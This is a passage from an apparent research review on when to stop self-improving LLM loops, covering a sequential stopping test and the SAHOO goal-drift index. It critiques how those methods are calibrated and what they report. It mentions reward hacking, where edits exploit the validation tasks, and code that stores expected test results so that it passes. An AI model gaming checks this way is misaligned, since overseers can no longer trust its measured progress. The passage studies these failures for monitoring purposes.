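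The stopping rule is part of a larger system that also gives unfamiliar samples more weight in training. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the stopping rule alone raised the average score by 2.31 points, the weighting alone raised it by 1.09, and the two together raised it by 3.37, almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. These figures are averages over five training runs, more than most experiments on closed loops have used.

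The signal also worked on a programming task, where it again fired one round before the peak. It is harder to use when the task changes mid-run. If a loop moves from algebra to geometry, C_t jumps whether or not the solver is learning, because the proxy has seen only algebra. The jump restarts the count of low rounds, so a loop that kept changing topics might never trigger the rule, even if its solver were getting worse.

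A measured null would also help interpret C_t, because the proxy has trained on the old text and should predict it slightly better than new text of exactly the same kind. Training the proxy on half of a round's text and scoring both halves would show how large C_t is when nothing has changed.

### Stopping as a sequential test

*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) presents the decision to stop as a statistical test that can be checked after every round. The loops it studies edit prompts, written skills or programs, but not the model's weights. In each round, the system proposes an edit, and the old and new versions attempt the same validation tasks, which have known answers. For each task, X is +1 if the edit turns a failure into a success, −1 if it turns a success into a failure, and 0 if the outcome stays the same.

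The evidence for stopping starts at 1. Each task multiplies it by

1 + λ × (0.01 − X),

where 0.01 is the smallest average gain that Yin and colleagues consider worth another round, and λ controls how strongly each result counts. With λ = 0.4, a broken task multiplies the evidence by 1.404, an unchanged one by 1.004 and a fixed one by 0.604. The loop stops when the evidence reaches 20.

The untrained model in *Phantom Gains* lost nine problems, gained six and had the same result on the other 185, which would multiply the evidence by about 2.15. Four rounds like that would bring it to 21, so the test would stop a loop that was only producing noise. An edit that fixed 12 of the 200 tasks and broke four would multiply the evidence by 0.019.

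One good early round could therefore delay the alarm for a long time. To prevent this, Yin and colleagues start a new count every round and act on the highest one. They estimate that progress ended in the round where that count began, and the system returns the version from just before it. On SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, the test stopped a 40-round run at round 4 and returned the version from round 1. That version scored 82.43% on unseen questions, compared with 82.00% for the full run, and the loop used 91.6% fewer tokens. Token use fell by at least 48.4% on each of the three main benchmarks.

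The test guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 rounds if every edit still brings an expected gain of at least 0.01. More than 5% of runs could still stop too early. For example, a rule that stopped at random with a 5% chance each round would meet this guarantee, but it would cut short 87% of 40-round runs. Any single count has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 by mistake, but that limit doesn't apply to the highest of many counts, which is what the test uses. The test may do much better than the guarantee in practice.

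The guarantee also assumes that results on different tasks are independent given everything that happened before, and that λ is chosen before the results come in. The estimate of when progress ended further assumes that gains stay small once they become small. A loop that stalls for several rounds and then makes large gains again would violate this assumption.

The test also does not protect against reward hacking as such. An edit that exploits the validation tasks looks like progress and delays the alarm. On one benchmark, the test did stop before a late edit of this kind, but only because the gains had already ended. In principle, the same test could compare successive checkpoints of a solver whose weights are changing, but unlike C_t, it would need a labelled validation set.

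### Whether changed text shows changed goals

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, try to measure drift in a model's goals. In their loop, Qwen3-8B revises its answer to a task for up to 20 cycles, and the loop stops if a *Goal Drift Index* passes a threshold. The index combines four kinds of change in the output:

- meaning, with a weight of 0.38;
- statistical distribution, 0.29;
- structure and formatting, 0.21;
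- vocabulary, 0.12.

They fitted the weights by logistic regression to human judgements of whether an answer had drifted, and used the same calibration data to set the thresholds, including the main one of 0.44. They describe the calibration set as 18 tasks in one passage and six in another. With three cycles per task, that makes 54 or 18 observations, and either is a small sample for fitting four weights and a threshold. They also report that 173 of 189 tasks converged, but give this as both 27.5% and 91.5%. Only 91.5% matches those counts.

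The larger difficulty is that a change in the text is poor evidence of a change in goals. Turning a paragraph into a bulleted list changes its structure and vocabulary, and correcting a wrong answer changes its meaning, but a model can do either without changing its goal. The goal can also change while the text stays similar, since a program that stores the expected test results can look much like one that computes them. CHERRL's approach would test the index more fairly. One group of models could learn a known new goal while another learned only a new style, and the index should rise only for the first group.

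Sahoo and colleagues' own results give some reason for doubt. They also checked each answer against explicit rules, such as not inventing facts. On 63 programming tasks they found no violations, and the index averaged 0.320. On 63 tasks about common misconceptions they found 170 violations, 91 of them fabrications, but the index averaged only 0.354. That difference is small compared with the variation between tasks (a standard deviation of about 0.12), and both averages are well below the threshold.
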